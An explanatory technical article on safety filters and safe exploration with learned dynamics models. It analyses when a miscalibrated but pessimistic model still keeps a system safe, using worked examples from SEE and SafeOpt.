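# Conservative safety assessment under model uncertainty: when a pessimistic model keeps a system safe although it is wrong

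## What a safety check built on a learned model does

Conservative safety assessment means judging an action by an unfavourable prediction of its outcome instead of the most likely one. Engineers use it when a machine has to act in surroundings they cannot describe exactly, for example when a car drives on a road with unknown grip or a drone flies in gusty wind. The machine gathers data and fits a model of how its surroundings respond. Before each action, it runs the model and goes ahead only if every outcome the model allows is acceptable.

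Any fitted model has errors. The usual proof that the check works anyway assumes that the model's range of predictions always includes what will really happen, which is a strong assumption for a model fitted to limited data. Some models that break this assumption still don't cause accidents, because their errors only make the machine more careful than it needs to be.

### States, actions and an uncertain model

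The *state* of a system, x, is a list of numbers that suffices to characterise the machine and its surroundings at one moment. The *action*, u, is whatever the controller can set directly. The *dynamics*, f, is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action:

x_next = f(x, u)

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and *constraints* define the states the machine must stay in. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) illustrate these terms in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* with a small vehicle on a race track. The vehicle's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate, and its action consists of linear and angular acceleration. The constraints require the vehicle to stay between the track boundaries, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, and stay within a limit on its turn rate.

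The designer knows the constraints, having written them, but does not know the dynamics, f. In place of f, a learning system uses an *uncertain model*, f̂, which returns a set of possible next states for each state and action. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) define it this way in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They prefer a plain set to a probability distribution because they want no constraint violations at all, so even an improbable next state has to be safe.

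A designer can build such sets from physics. For a robot of known structure, the designer can collect the next states produced by all plausible values of mass, friction and damping. If no physical description exists, the designer can fit a Gaussian process, which gives a mean prediction with an error bar, or an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task whose disagreement serves as the error bar. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that the mean predictions of an ensemble's members already form a set-valued prediction.

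The usual proof requires *containment*, meaning that f(x, u) lies in f̂(x, u) for every state x and action u. In papers on safe learning, a model with this property is called "calibrated" or "well-calibrated", and a model without it is miscalibrated.

### Why obeying the constraints now is not enough

Thomas and colleagues draw two cars approaching a pedestrian. The first is so close and fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once, while the second still has room to slow down. They call the first car's state *irrecoverable*, meaning that it violates no constraint but every possible sequence of actions from it ends in a violation. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make the same point in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, using a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

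A controller that looks only a short way ahead can steer into a state where a safety violation is unavoidable. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated emergency-braking task. Their controller planned five steps ahead and had no requirement on where the plan should end, so it pursued its driving objective in the early steps. By the fourth step it was braking as hard as it could, but a violation was already unavoidable. The problem disappeared when the planning horizon was long enough.

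No check can step through an infinite future one moment at a time. The way out is to work with an *invariant* set, a set of states in which the system, once inside, can stay forever. If all the states in the set obey the constraints, then staying inside settles the question for all future time, and each step only has to preserve membership. With a learned model, the check keeps account of actions as well as states, because at a given speed and distance braking may be fine and accelerating fatal. The *certified zone* is a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

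1. Every state that appears in it obeys the constraints.
2. For every pair (x, u) in it, every next state in f̂(x, u) also appears in it, with at least one action that the check would accept there.

It is easy to find some invariant set, since a robot that never moves stays in one, but Hsu and colleagues point out that customers may not want such a robot. A large invariant set is harder to find. The model's uncertainty limits its size, because the second property is harder to meet when f̂ allows more next states. In the safe-exploration paper, Yang and colleagues ran their algorithm on a simulated pendulum, starting from predicted sets of different widths. With an initial radius of 3 grid units, the algorithm eventually certified about 52% of the state-action pairs that were safe under the true dynamics. With a radius of 4, it certified about 10%. Nothing unsafe happened in either run, but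 wide predictions can leave a machine with very few permitted actions.

### The safety filter and its guarantee

A *safety filter* is the component that applies the check at run time. Hsu and colleagues divide it into three parts: a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, an intervention scheme that changes the action if the monitor rejects it, and a *fallback policy*, which is the behaviour the system can switch to when no other action passes. For a car or a wheeled robot, the fallback may just be full braking.

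One kind of monitor simulates the proposed action followed by a number of steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if all the predicted paths avoid failure and end in a set known to be safe, such as standing still. Another kind looks up a *safety value function*, a number computed in advance for each state or state-action pair. Papers differ on whether a high value means safe or dangerous. In the function that Wang and colleagues present, high means safe. The value is the smallest margin to failure over all future time under the best possible control, and a state passes if its value is zero or more. In the function that Yang and colleagues use for safe exploration, high means dangerous. The value is γ^N, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 and N is the number of steps until the earliest violation that the model allows, so it is zero when the model allows no violation at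 any future step.

Some filters switch outright to the fallback, which can make the machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. Others choose the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, which gives a smoother correction.

The filter keeps the machine safe by ensuring that it can always switch to a fallback, even if it never does. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback passes the monitor at the start, and the filter never allows an action that fails the monitor when the fallback passes, then the machine stays safe forever, whatever the task policy proposes. They require the monitor to pass only safe actions, but the theorem still holds if it also rejects many harmless ones.

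All of this presupposes that predictions bear some relation to events, and containment supplies the link. The argument is short:

> Every state in f̂(x, u) is acceptable.
> The true next state f(x, u) is in f̂(x, u).
> Therefore the true next state is acceptable.

If "acceptable" means that the state is in the certified zone, then an accepted action also exists from that state, and the same argument applies at every later step.

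Methods that learn from data usually assume containment in a probabilistic form. The model supplies a mean prediction μ and an uncertainty σ, and the methods assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within a band of βσ around μ in every coordinate, for all states and actions at once. The factor β sets the width of the band. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses bands of this kind to track an energy-like quantity that must fall at each step for the system to settle. It certifies only states where this quantity falls even at the upper end of the band. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) bases a safety filter on the same assumption. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) intersects the bands from all rounds of learning so far, so the true next state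 must lie inside every one of them.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls the containment assumption very common. The assumption holds for dynamics that belong to a known class of smooth functions with a known bound on their size, but it has weaker support for neural networks. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes obtaining a provably well-calibrated learned model as a challenging open question, especially when the system moves into conditions unlike its training data, and uses the mean predictions of an ensemble as a coarse approximation. Because a machine that explores enters such conditions on purpose, it matters what happens when containment fails.

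### A car braking in front of a wall

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall, its fallback is full braking, and the learned model estimates that full braking gives a deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s². At a constant deceleration a, a car with speed v stops in v²/(2a) metres. The worst case is 4 m/s², which gives 100/8 = 12.5 m, so the check requires at least 12.5 m of clear road.

The check accepts a distance d and a speed v if d is at least v²/8. The set of accepted states is invariant under full braking as long as the true deceleration a is at least 4. Slowing from v to a lower speed w takes (v² − w²)/(2a) metres, which is at most (v² − w²)/8, so at least w²/8 metres remain. The calculation does not use the upper end of the model's range, 5.

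Now suppose the true deceleration is 6 m/s². After one second of full braking the car is moving at 4 m/s, but the model predicted a speed between 5 and 6 m/s. The true speed is outside the predicted set, so containment fails and the three-line argument no longer applies. Yet the car stops in 8.3 m, with more than 4 m to spare. The car remains safe, but the check is stricter than necessary because it forbids the car to be between 8.3 and 12.5 m from the wall at the initial speed, where it could still stop in time.

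Now suppose the true deceleration is 3 m/s². After one second the car is moving at 7 m/s, which is again 1 m/s outside the predicted set. Braking to a stop takes 16.7 m in total, but the car has only 12.5 m, so it hits the wall at 5 m/s. The monitor would detect the problem before then. When the car has slowed to 8 m/s, it has 6.5 m left, and the check requires 8 m at that speed. But the brakes are already fully on, so there is no safer action to switch to.

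The model is miscalibrated in both cases, and an accuracy measure that ignored the sign of the error would score them equally, but only the second error is dangerous. Which direction of error is dangerous depends on the constraint as well as the model. If a lorry is close behind the car, for example, brakes stronger than predicted could be the problem.

### Two meanings of "calibrated" and two kinds of pessimism

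In forecasting, "calibrated" means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. This is a different property from containment. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the word in the forecasting sense and explains why calibration matters for safety. If a planner's 90% interval for the next state lies in a safe area but covers the true state less than 90% of the time, the machine is more likely to enter a failure state than predicted.

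Calibration and containment do not imply each other. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses one time in ten, and each miss is a failure of containment. A model that put every car's deceleration between 0 and 20 m/s² would always contain the true value, but as a 90% interval it would be badly calibrated. The probabilistic assumption with β and δ is closer to containment than to calibration, because it gives the probability that all the bands hold everywhere at once.

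Matching frequencies also ignores the direction of the error, which mattered at the wall. Two models' 90% intervals can each miss 10% of the time, one always because the brakes were better than predicted and the other always because they were worse, and the frequency test cannot tell them apart. The 2019 paper notes that an uncalibrated model may still be effective if it ranks the available actions correctly. That remark is about expected reward, not safety, but similar reasoning applies to safety, since a wrong prediction does no harm if it still leads to the right decision.

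"Pessimism" also has two meanings. Worst-case pessimism judges an action by the most harmful outcome in the predicted set. Pessimism about an average adds a margin to the action's expected harm. Suppose an ensemble of five models predicts decelerations of 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6 m/s². The stopping distances from 10 m/s average 10.7 m, and a 10% margin raises that to 11.7 m. The worst case is 16.7 m. A check that requires 11.7 m is pessimistic compared with the average, but if the first model is correct, a car that starts braking 11.7 m from a wall will still hit it.

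A method proven safe and the one actually tested are easy to mix up because the same paper can contain both. Thomas and colleagues prove their safety theorem for a method that takes the minimum value over all predicted next states, where high values mean safe and rewarding actions. The algorithm they ran averages over the ensemble instead, because this worked better in experiments; they suspect that the minimum was too conservative and hampered exploration. Their theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm they tested. Hsu and colleagues make a related distinction between robust guarantees, which cover every outcome in a bounded set, and probabilistic ones, which allow a small chance of failure even when all the modelling assumptions are true.

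Thomas and colleagues use containment at only one step of the worst-case proof, to show that the minimum over the predicted states cannot exceed the true value, because those states include the true one. The rest of the proof depends only on that inequality. An inequality of this kind can hold for other reasons, as it did for the car with the better brakes. Yang and colleagues say in their discussion of safe exploration that containment is not the only condition for safety and that a sufficiently pessimistic model will also do. This raises the question of what must be true of a wrong model for the check to stay valid.

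## The condition under which a wrong model still keeps the system safe

Yang, Zheng and Li state a requirement of this kind for Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE), the algorithm they ran on the pendulum. The requirement is a single inequality, given without proof in the discussion near the end of their paper. They do not specify which of two functions it refers to. The inequality is enough for safety with one function, but a four-state example shows that it is not enough with the other.

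### A function that counts the steps to a violation

SEE measures danger with the value function G = γ^N, where N is the number of steps until a constraint is violated. Yang, Zheng and Li call G the *constraint decay function*. They count N by assuming that the next state is always the worst one the model allows and that the controller always responds with the best available action. With γ = 0.9, G is 1 if the state already violates a constraint, 0.9 if a violation follows in one step, about 0.35 if it follows in ten, and 0 if it never comes. The certified zone is the set of state-action pairs (x, u) where G is zero.

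A G of 0.35 means only that a violation could be ten steps away, not that it has a 35% chance of happening. In their tutorial on feasibility, Yang and colleagues compare G with the "safety critic", a function that does estimate the probability of a future violation in a system with random behaviour. Other functions can identify the same safe region as G. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses both G and a function built from a count of violations, and notes that the region is the same because only the location of the zeros matters.

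To compute G, the algorithm uses an equation that links the danger now to the danger one step later. Yang, Zheng and Li call it the "risky Bellman equation":

G(x, u) = 1, if x violates a constraint; otherwise
G(x, u) = γ · max over x' in f̂(x, u) of min over u' of G(x', u')

The maximum selects the worst predicted next state, the minimum selects the best response to it, and γ accounts for the step in between. The algorithm starts from any guess for G and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same solution.

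It helps to have a symbol for the danger of a state when the controller chooses its best action there:

D(x) = min over u of G(x, u)

A state belongs to the certified zone if D(x) = 0, because then at least one action there passes the check.

### Enlarging the zone and shrinking the model

SEE alternates between finding the largest certified zone that the current model allows and exploring that zone to collect data. It uses the data to narrow the model's predictions, which may allow a larger zone in the next round.

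Inside the zone, the system narrows the predicted set for each state-action pair by trying the pair and replacing the set with the next state it observes. Outside the zone it has no observations, so it assumes a limit on how fast the dynamics can change. This limit is a *Lipschitz constant*, L, which means that two next states are never further apart than L times the distance between the state-action pairs that produced them.

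Suppose positions lie on a line and every position beyond 17 is a crash. A certified pair leads to position 10, a second pair is at distance 3 from the certified pair, and L = 3. The second pair's next state must then lie within 3 × 3 = 9 of position 10, so between 1 and 19. If the model's predictions for the second pair include position 25, SEE can delete that prediction.

The rounds continue until neither the zone nor the model changes, a state Yang, Zheng and Li call the equilibrium of safe exploration. They prove that the predicted sets only shrink and the zone only grows, so the process must stop on a finite grid. They also show that finding every deletable prediction is at least as hard as a well-known graph problem with no known fast algorithm. Their practical version compares two pairs at a time and misses some deletions, which can leave the final zone smaller.

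If the model's initial sets of possible next states contain the true ones, and L is at least as large as the true constant, no round deletes a true next state. The proofs assume both conditions.

### The inequality

The discussion then considers a model without containment. According to Yang, Zheng and Li, the system remains safe if, for every state x and action u,

max over x' in f̂(x, u) of min over u' of G(x', u') ≥ min over u' of G(f(x, u), u')

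or, in the shorter notation,

max over x' in f̂(x, u) of D(x') ≥ D(f(x, u))

Under the *pessimism condition*, the worst predicted next state must be at least as dangerous as the true one. The paper gives the correct formula but introduces it with a sentence that wrongly requires the worst-case prediction to be "lower" than the true value. High values of G mean danger, so a lower prediction would be optimistic.

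Containment implies the inequality for any function D, because the true next state is one of the candidates for the maximum. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every function D, it holds for the function that equals 1 at the true next state and 0 everywhere else, which requires the true next state to be in the predicted set. So containment is equivalent to the pessimism condition holding for every danger function, while a safety check uses only one.

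The paper uses G on both sides without specifying whether it means the function computed from the model or the one for the true dynamics. We write Ĝ for the function computed from the model and G_f for the one for the true dynamics, with D̂ and D_f for the corresponding dangers of a state. The system can compute Ĝ but not G_f.

### If G is the model's own function

Suppose the inequality holds for Ĝ. Let T_f stand for one application of the right-hand side of the risky Bellman equation with the true next state f(x, u) in place of the worst predicted one. Then:

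1. Ĝ solves the model's equation, so the model's right-hand side, applied to Ĝ, gives Ĝ back.
2. By the inequality, putting the true next state in place of the worst predicted one cannot raise the result. So Ĝ ≥ T_f Ĝ at every pair.
3. T_f is monotone, which means that it preserves the order of two functions when one is at least as high as the other everywhere. Applying it repeatedly to both sides gives Ĝ ≥ T_f Ĝ ≥ T_f T_f Ĝ, and so on.
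4. T_f is a contraction, which means that each application reduces the largest distance to G_f by at least the factor γ. The sequence therefore converges to G_f, and Ĝ ≥ G_f.

The model therefore never underestimates the danger of a pair. If Ĝ is zero, G_f is zero too, so every certified pair is truly recoverable.

After each step, the machine also needs another action that passes the check, and the inequality guarantees that one exists. If (x, u) is in the certified zone, then x obeys the constraints and every predicted next state has D̂ = 0. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so the right side, D̂(f(x, u)), must also be zero. This means some action passes the check at the true next state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the certified zone is invariant under the true dynamics.

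This last argument uses the inequality only on certified pairs, where it says exactly that the true next state is in the certified zone. Elsewhere the model can underestimate the danger without causing an accident, because the filter doesn't permit those actions anyway. (The numbers would matter to a machine that had already left the zone and wanted the least bad action.)

This condition is close to assuming the conclusion, since the designer wanted to prove that the zone is invariant under f, but it still shows how much error is tolerable. Suppose the zone covers 1,000 states and the model predicts 5 of them as possible next states. Containment requires the true next state to be one of the 5, while the pessimism condition allows any of the 1,000. The prediction for a certified pair can therefore be badly wrong, as long as both the prediction and the true next state fall inside the zone.

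### The same idea in neighbouring fields

The four-step proof has a close precedent in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019), which studies how to find a policy from logged data together with a lower bound on its true return, the total reward it earns on average. High values are good there, so the signs are reversed. The paper proves that a worst-case value function is a valid lower bound if its worst-case update is no higher than its true update. This condition needs to hold only for the value function that the method computed.

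They object to confidence regions, sets built to contain the true transition probabilities with, say, 95% probability, because such sets protect every policy and every value function simultaneously, even though only one policy will be deployed. They define a "safety-sufficient" set, which contains the transition probabilities that would give a low enough value, and show that the model's set only has to overlap with it.

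They also measured how much the stronger requirement loosens the bounds. In a simulated one-step problem with a 95% confidence target, the bounds from confidence regions were never too high in 200 datasets. Their method's bounds were closer to the true values and were too high 5% of the time, which is what a 95% target permits. In two larger problems, no robust method produced a bound that was too high, so even the less conservative method was more cautious than necessary. These bounds apply only to average return, and a policy with a good average return can still sometimes crash.

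Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) had made a similar point about single decisions in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*. In robust optimisation, the designer chooses a decision that satisfies a constraint for every value of the unknown quantities in some set. They point out that, contrary to intuition, the set need not contain the true values with probability 95% for the constraint to hold with probability 95%, because many values outside the set also satisfy the constraint. Their condition is that the set reaches at least as far in every direction as the 95% quantile of the true distribution in that direction.

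A set that contains very few of the possible outcomes can still ensure that a constraint holds with high probability. For example, if ten independent quantities each have a standard normal distribution, a ball of radius 1.645 around zero contains only about 1.2% of outcomes. Yet any linear constraint that holds throughout the ball also holds for at least 95% of outcomes, because the outcome's component in any given direction is below 1.645 with 95% probability. A ball that contained 95% of outcomes would need a radius of about 4.3. The guarantee covers only one constraint and one decision, and it allows a 5% chance of failure, which would add up quickly for a machine that decides many times a second.

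The pessimism condition is also related to the principle of value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) treats two models as equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of functions and policies. A model can then ignore any detail of the world that doesn't affect those updates. The pessimism condition is weaker in one respect, because it allows the model's update to differ from the true one, but only by overestimating the danger.

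### If G is the true function

If the inequality holds for G_f instead, a similar proof gives Ĝ ≥ G_f. The proof starts from G_f and repeatedly applies the model's right-hand side. The first application cannot lower the function because of the inequality, so the later ones cannot either, by monotonicity, and the sequence rises to Ĝ. Every certified pair is therefore still truly recoverable.

But the argument for the next step fails. The inequality now implies that the true next state is recoverable under the true dynamics, but not that the model can be used to find an action that works there.

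Consider a system with a start state s, a state a that is safe forever, a state b, and a crash. The start state has one action, "go". State b has two actions, one that leads to a and one that leads to the crash. With γ = 0.9:

| State and action | True next state | Predicted next states | G_f | Ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, go | b | a | 0 | 0 |
| a, stay | a | a | 0 | 0 |
| b, action 1 | a | a or crash | 0 | 0.9 |
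| b, action 2 | crash | a or crash | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The prediction for "go" is wrong, since the system will arrive at b and the model allows only a. Containment holds for every other pair. The inequality for G_f holds everywhere, including at s, where both sides are zero because a is safe and b is truly recoverable through action 1.

The filter accepts "go" because Ĝ is zero, and the system arrives at b. Neither action passes the check there, and both have a value of 0.9, so the filter cannot rank them. If it picks action 2, the system crashes, even though it had satisfied every constraint until then and was never in an irrecoverable state before its final choice. The crash happens because the filter cannot identify which action would save the system.

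With Ĝ in the inequality, the same example fails the condition at s, as it should, because the worst predicted next state has D̂(a) = 0 but the true next state has D̂(b) = 0.9.

The inequality supports the paper's safety claim only if both sides use the model's own function. The paper compares a "prediction under the uncertain model" with a "value under the true model", which might suggest putting Ĝ on the left and G_f on the right. That version also gives Ĝ ≥ G_f, but the example satisfies it too, so it has the same gap.

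A system could avoid the problem at b if it had a fallback policy that was known to work there without consulting the model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* has a policy known in advance to be safe, which would already specify what to do at a state like b. The paper's filter adds the cost so far, the cost of the proposed action, and the worst-case future cost if the known policy then takes over. It permits the action only while the total stays below a budget. The lemma that proves safety assumes containment in every episode, but overestimating the future cost seems sufficient here too, because the model set enters the calculation as a worst case over its members.

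### Learning can remove the pessimism

The proof covers a fixed model, while SEE changes its model in every round. This matters because correct pruning preserves containment but may leave the model no longer pessimistic.

In the earlier example of positions on a line, a certified pair led to 10, a second pair lies at a distance of 3 from it, and L = 3 is a correct constant. Suppose the second pair's true next state is 18, which is a crash, and the model predicts 12 or 25. Containment fails because the prediction omits 18, but 25 is also a crash, so the pessimism condition holds and the filter forbids the pair.

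SEE now uses the observation at 10 to narrow the model. It deletes position 25, which is more than 9 away from 10, and only 12 remains. If 12 is in the certified zone, the second pair passes the check in the next round, and a system that tries it goes to 18 and crashes. The observation and the Lipschitz constant were both accurate. SEE was right to delete the false prediction of 25, but only that prediction had kept the system from crashing.

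If the model had predicted only 25, the deletion would have left an empty set. An empty set trivially meets the certified zone's requirement that every predicted next state be in the zone, so a program would have to reject empty sets explicitly. Containment prevents both problems because the true next state always remains in the set.

Petrik and Russell faced a related difficulty, because their condition refers to the value function computed from the model, so changing the model changes the condition. Their algorithm alternates between the two until the model meets the condition, and it may never finish. For states where it does not finish, they suggest using an ordinary confidence region instead. A version of SEE for miscalibrated models would likewise have to recheck the inequality after each round of pruning.

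### Checking the condition without knowing the dynamics

The right side of the inequality contains f(x, u), which is unknown. For a certified pair, taking the action and checking whether the system lands in the certified zone tests the condition exactly. But if the test fails, the system is already in a state with no approved action.

SEE replaces each prediction inside the zone with the observed next state, so a pair's next state is known after the first visit, at least when there is no noise. The risk is concentrated in first visits. If a round adds 200 pairs to the zone, the safety of exploring them depends on 200 untested predictions. A designer could watch for observed next states that fall outside the predicted set but inside the zone. Such a miss does no harm by itself, but it shows that containment has failed and that safety now depends on the direction of the errors.

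Some methods test invariance directly from data, without a model, for systems whose controller is already fixed. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) finds provably invariant sets from observed pairs of successive states and a bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) uses trajectories from randomly chosen starting states. Its guarantee is weaker because a small fraction ε of states may lie in the set and still lead out of it. A machine that regularly passes through one of those states will leave the set, however small ε is.

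Both methods need samples from the whole region the system is allowed to occupy. They can get these in a simulator, or on a test bench where failures do little harm. A system that explores to learn how to stay safe can't start from arbitrary untested states, because it may be unable to recover from some of them.

Petrik and Russell replace the unknown truth with a probability distribution over possible truths, and draw 1,000 samples from it for each state and action to find how low the value has to be. For a certified zone, the analogous test would draw many possible versions of the dynamics and count how often a certified pair leads out of the zone. The result depends on how good the distribution is. If the designer's assumptions rule out the true dynamics, drawing more samples will not reveal the error.

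A designer may also know from physics the direction of the model's errors, as with the car whose brakes were better than modeled. Knowing the direction is less demanding than knowing the dynamics, but it requires an argument that covers every certified pair, including those the system has not tried.

### What the experiments tested

Yang, Zheng and Li ran SEE on three simulated tasks and report no constraint violations. The double integrator is a point that moves along a line, and the action changes its speed. The pendulum has to stay within limits on angle and speed, and the unicycle has to avoid a rectangular obstacle while moving at constant speed. The last column of the table gives the share of truly safe state-action pairs that the algorithm had certified when it stopped.

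| Task | L | Rounds | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 95.78% |

For the double integrator, the true Lipschitz constant L is about 1.73. When L was set to 2.00, about 16% too high, the algorithm lost nearly the whole zone. A higher L allows fewer deletions, so the predicted sets outside the zone stay wide and no new pairs pass the check. The decline is abrupt because each round depends on the one before, and every round made enough progress to continue at 1.90 but not at 2.00.

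The results also depended on what the algorithm was given at the start. In the main double-integrator run, it was given the exact dynamics in a small area around the rest position. Without them, it certified 0.04% of the safe pairs and stopped after one round. The unicycle had no such area, and its zone grew instead from the states beyond the obstacle, where driving on was obviously safe.

None of these runs was set up to test the pessimism condition. For the double integrator, the paper defines each initial predicted set as a ball centred on the true next state, so containment holds by construction. (The printed formula cuts the balls off at the edge of the grid, but the text treats leaving the grid as a violation.) For the other two tasks, the paper gives a radius for the initial sets and mentions no other way of placing them, so they were presumably built the same way. When containment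 holds, the inequality is automatically true, and there should be no violations, as expected from the ordinary proof.

The pendulum may be an accidental exception. According to the paper's equation, one extra unit of torque changes the angular speed by 0.9 rad/s in one time step, which is 4.5 grid steps. If the algorithm measured distances in grid steps, as the initial radius of 3 suggests, the true Lipschitz constant is above 4. The run used 3.00 overall and 2.00 for changes in the action alone, so the pruning could have deleted true next states. Yang, Zheng and Li don't report a check for this. When they raised the constant for actions from 2.00 to 3.00, the certified share fell from 52.05% to 9.88%, so the higher share may have depended on a value that was too low.

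Underestimating L is likely to make unsafe actions look safe. Pruning deletes the predictions that differ most from what the system has observed, and everything it has observed was safe. In the example on the line, if the model had correctly included position 18 but the designer had set L to 2 instead of 3, the algorithm would have kept only predictions between 4 and 16, deleting the true crash at 18 and leaving the safe prediction at 12.

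For real systems, Yang, Zheng and Li suggest estimating L from earlier data. Their method records the steepest change between sampled pairs, repeats this many times, and fits a distribution to the maxima to estimate L. They also advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. But one can't tell from the size of the zone whether L is too low. If the zone suddenly grows, the estimate could finally be tight enough, or the algorithm could have begun to delete true outcomes.

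A direct test of the inequality would need initial sets that miss the true next state. On the same grids, one could shift every predicted set towards the constraint boundary in one series of runs and away from it in another, then count the violations in each. The example with the deleted prediction suggests that, after a few rounds of learning, violations could appear even when the sets are shifted towards the boundary.

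## Safe tuning with confidence bands that were set too narrow

Engineers often tune a machine by trial: they choose a few numbers, such as the gains of a controller, run the machine and score the result. *Bayesian optimisation* automates the search by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next trial. Safe Bayesian optimisation also requires that no trial score below a safety threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced this problem and an algorithm for it, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can cause pain. They tested the algorithm on measurements from rats.

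A trial does not change the conditions for the next one, so the check needs no invariant set. Let q(z) be the true score of setting z, and let h be the threshold above which a setting is safe. The model gives a range of possible scores for each setting, and safety depends only on the lower edge, which must not be above q(z). If the upper edge is too low, the algorithm may miss the best setting, but safety is unaffected.

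### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the engineers know to be safe. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. For every setting, this gives a mean μ and a width σ, which is small near tested settings and larger further away.
2. Form the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, and keep only the part that overlaps with the setting's intervals from earlier rounds.
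3. Accept the settings whose lower edge is at least h.
4. Among the accepted settings, keep those that might be the best and those whose measurement might lead to more accepted settings.
5. Test the setting with the widest remaining interval.

In the original version, step 3 also uses a Lipschitz constant, the limit on steepness that SEE used for exploration. SafeOpt accepts a new setting if the lower edge at an already accepted setting is high enough that even the steepest possible fall between the two would stay above h. Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can instead test the new setting's own lower edge.

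If the intervals contain q at every setting and in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, then with that probability SafeOpt provably never tests an unsafe setting and comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the proofs to several constraints at once, and these proofs also require the intervals to contain the true values.

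SafeOpt does not correct a wrong acceptance. Step 2 can raise a setting's lower edge but never reduce it, so an edge that is too high in one round stays too high even when later measurements contradict it. At best, the old and new intervals no longer overlap, which proves that one of them was wrong.

### Where β comes from

A Gaussian process relies on a *kernel*, k(z, z'), a function that specifies how closely the scores of two settings are related. For the usual kernels, it is largest when the settings are identical (1, in the calculations below) and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One can build a score function by adding up bumps with the kernel's shape, each with its own centre z_i and height α_i. The *RKHS norm* of such a sum is

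‖q‖ = √( Σ α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j) ), summed over all pairs i, j

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that these sums generate. A gentle hill needs only one low bump, so its norm is small. The norm is large for a function that drops steeply over a distance much shorter than the kernel's width, because that function needs tall positive and negative bumps side by side. The norm also depends on the units of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the norm.

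Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula for β that can be evaluated during a run:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

B is an upper bound on the norm of q, R is a bound on the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of tested settings, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The noise, the data and δ determine the second term, but B must be obtained separately.

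For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 4.3 after a single measurement, so β is about 14.3 if B is 10. The formula in the original SafeOpt paper gives much wider bands because it has large numerical constants. After ten rounds with δ = 0.01, it gives a β above 300, even if its term for the information in the data is only 1.

### An unsafe setting that passes the check

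Suppose there is no noise and the threshold h is 0. The engineers have tested one setting and measured a score of 1. The kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings. A new setting lies at d = 0.286, where the kernel value is 0.96. The Gaussian process then predicts

μ = 0.96 × 1 = 0.96
σ = √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28

Suppose the true function is a bump of height 14.71 centred on the tested setting, minus a bump of height 14.29 centred on the new one. Its score is 1 at the tested setting, which matches the measurement, and −0.16 at the new one, which is unsafe. Its norm is √17, or about 4.12. Without noise, a valid β is an upper bound on the norm, so β should be at least 4.12.

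| β | Lower edge, μ − βσ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | accept |
| 3 | 0.12 | accept |
| 4.12 | −0.19 | reject |

With β at 2 or 3, the check accepts an unsafe setting. The same β would have been harmless if the function had curved upwards. A function with a score of 2.08 at the new setting has the same norm, 4.12, and also lies outside the band for β = 2, which ends at 1.52. As with the car's brakes, the two errors are the same size and differ only in direction.

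Step 5 makes the error more harmful. After one measurement, the interval is widest at the accepted setting furthest from the tested one, so SafeOpt would test that setting next. For β = 2, this setting is at d = 0.47, where the true score is −0.88.

### What guessed values of β did in tests

According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they know of replaces the formula for β with a rule of thumb. The usual choice is a constant of 2, 3 or 4. For example, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tuned the controller of a four-rotor drone with β = 2.

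They first checked how often containment fails with this value. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each, 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements. On average, the true function left the band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. This failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

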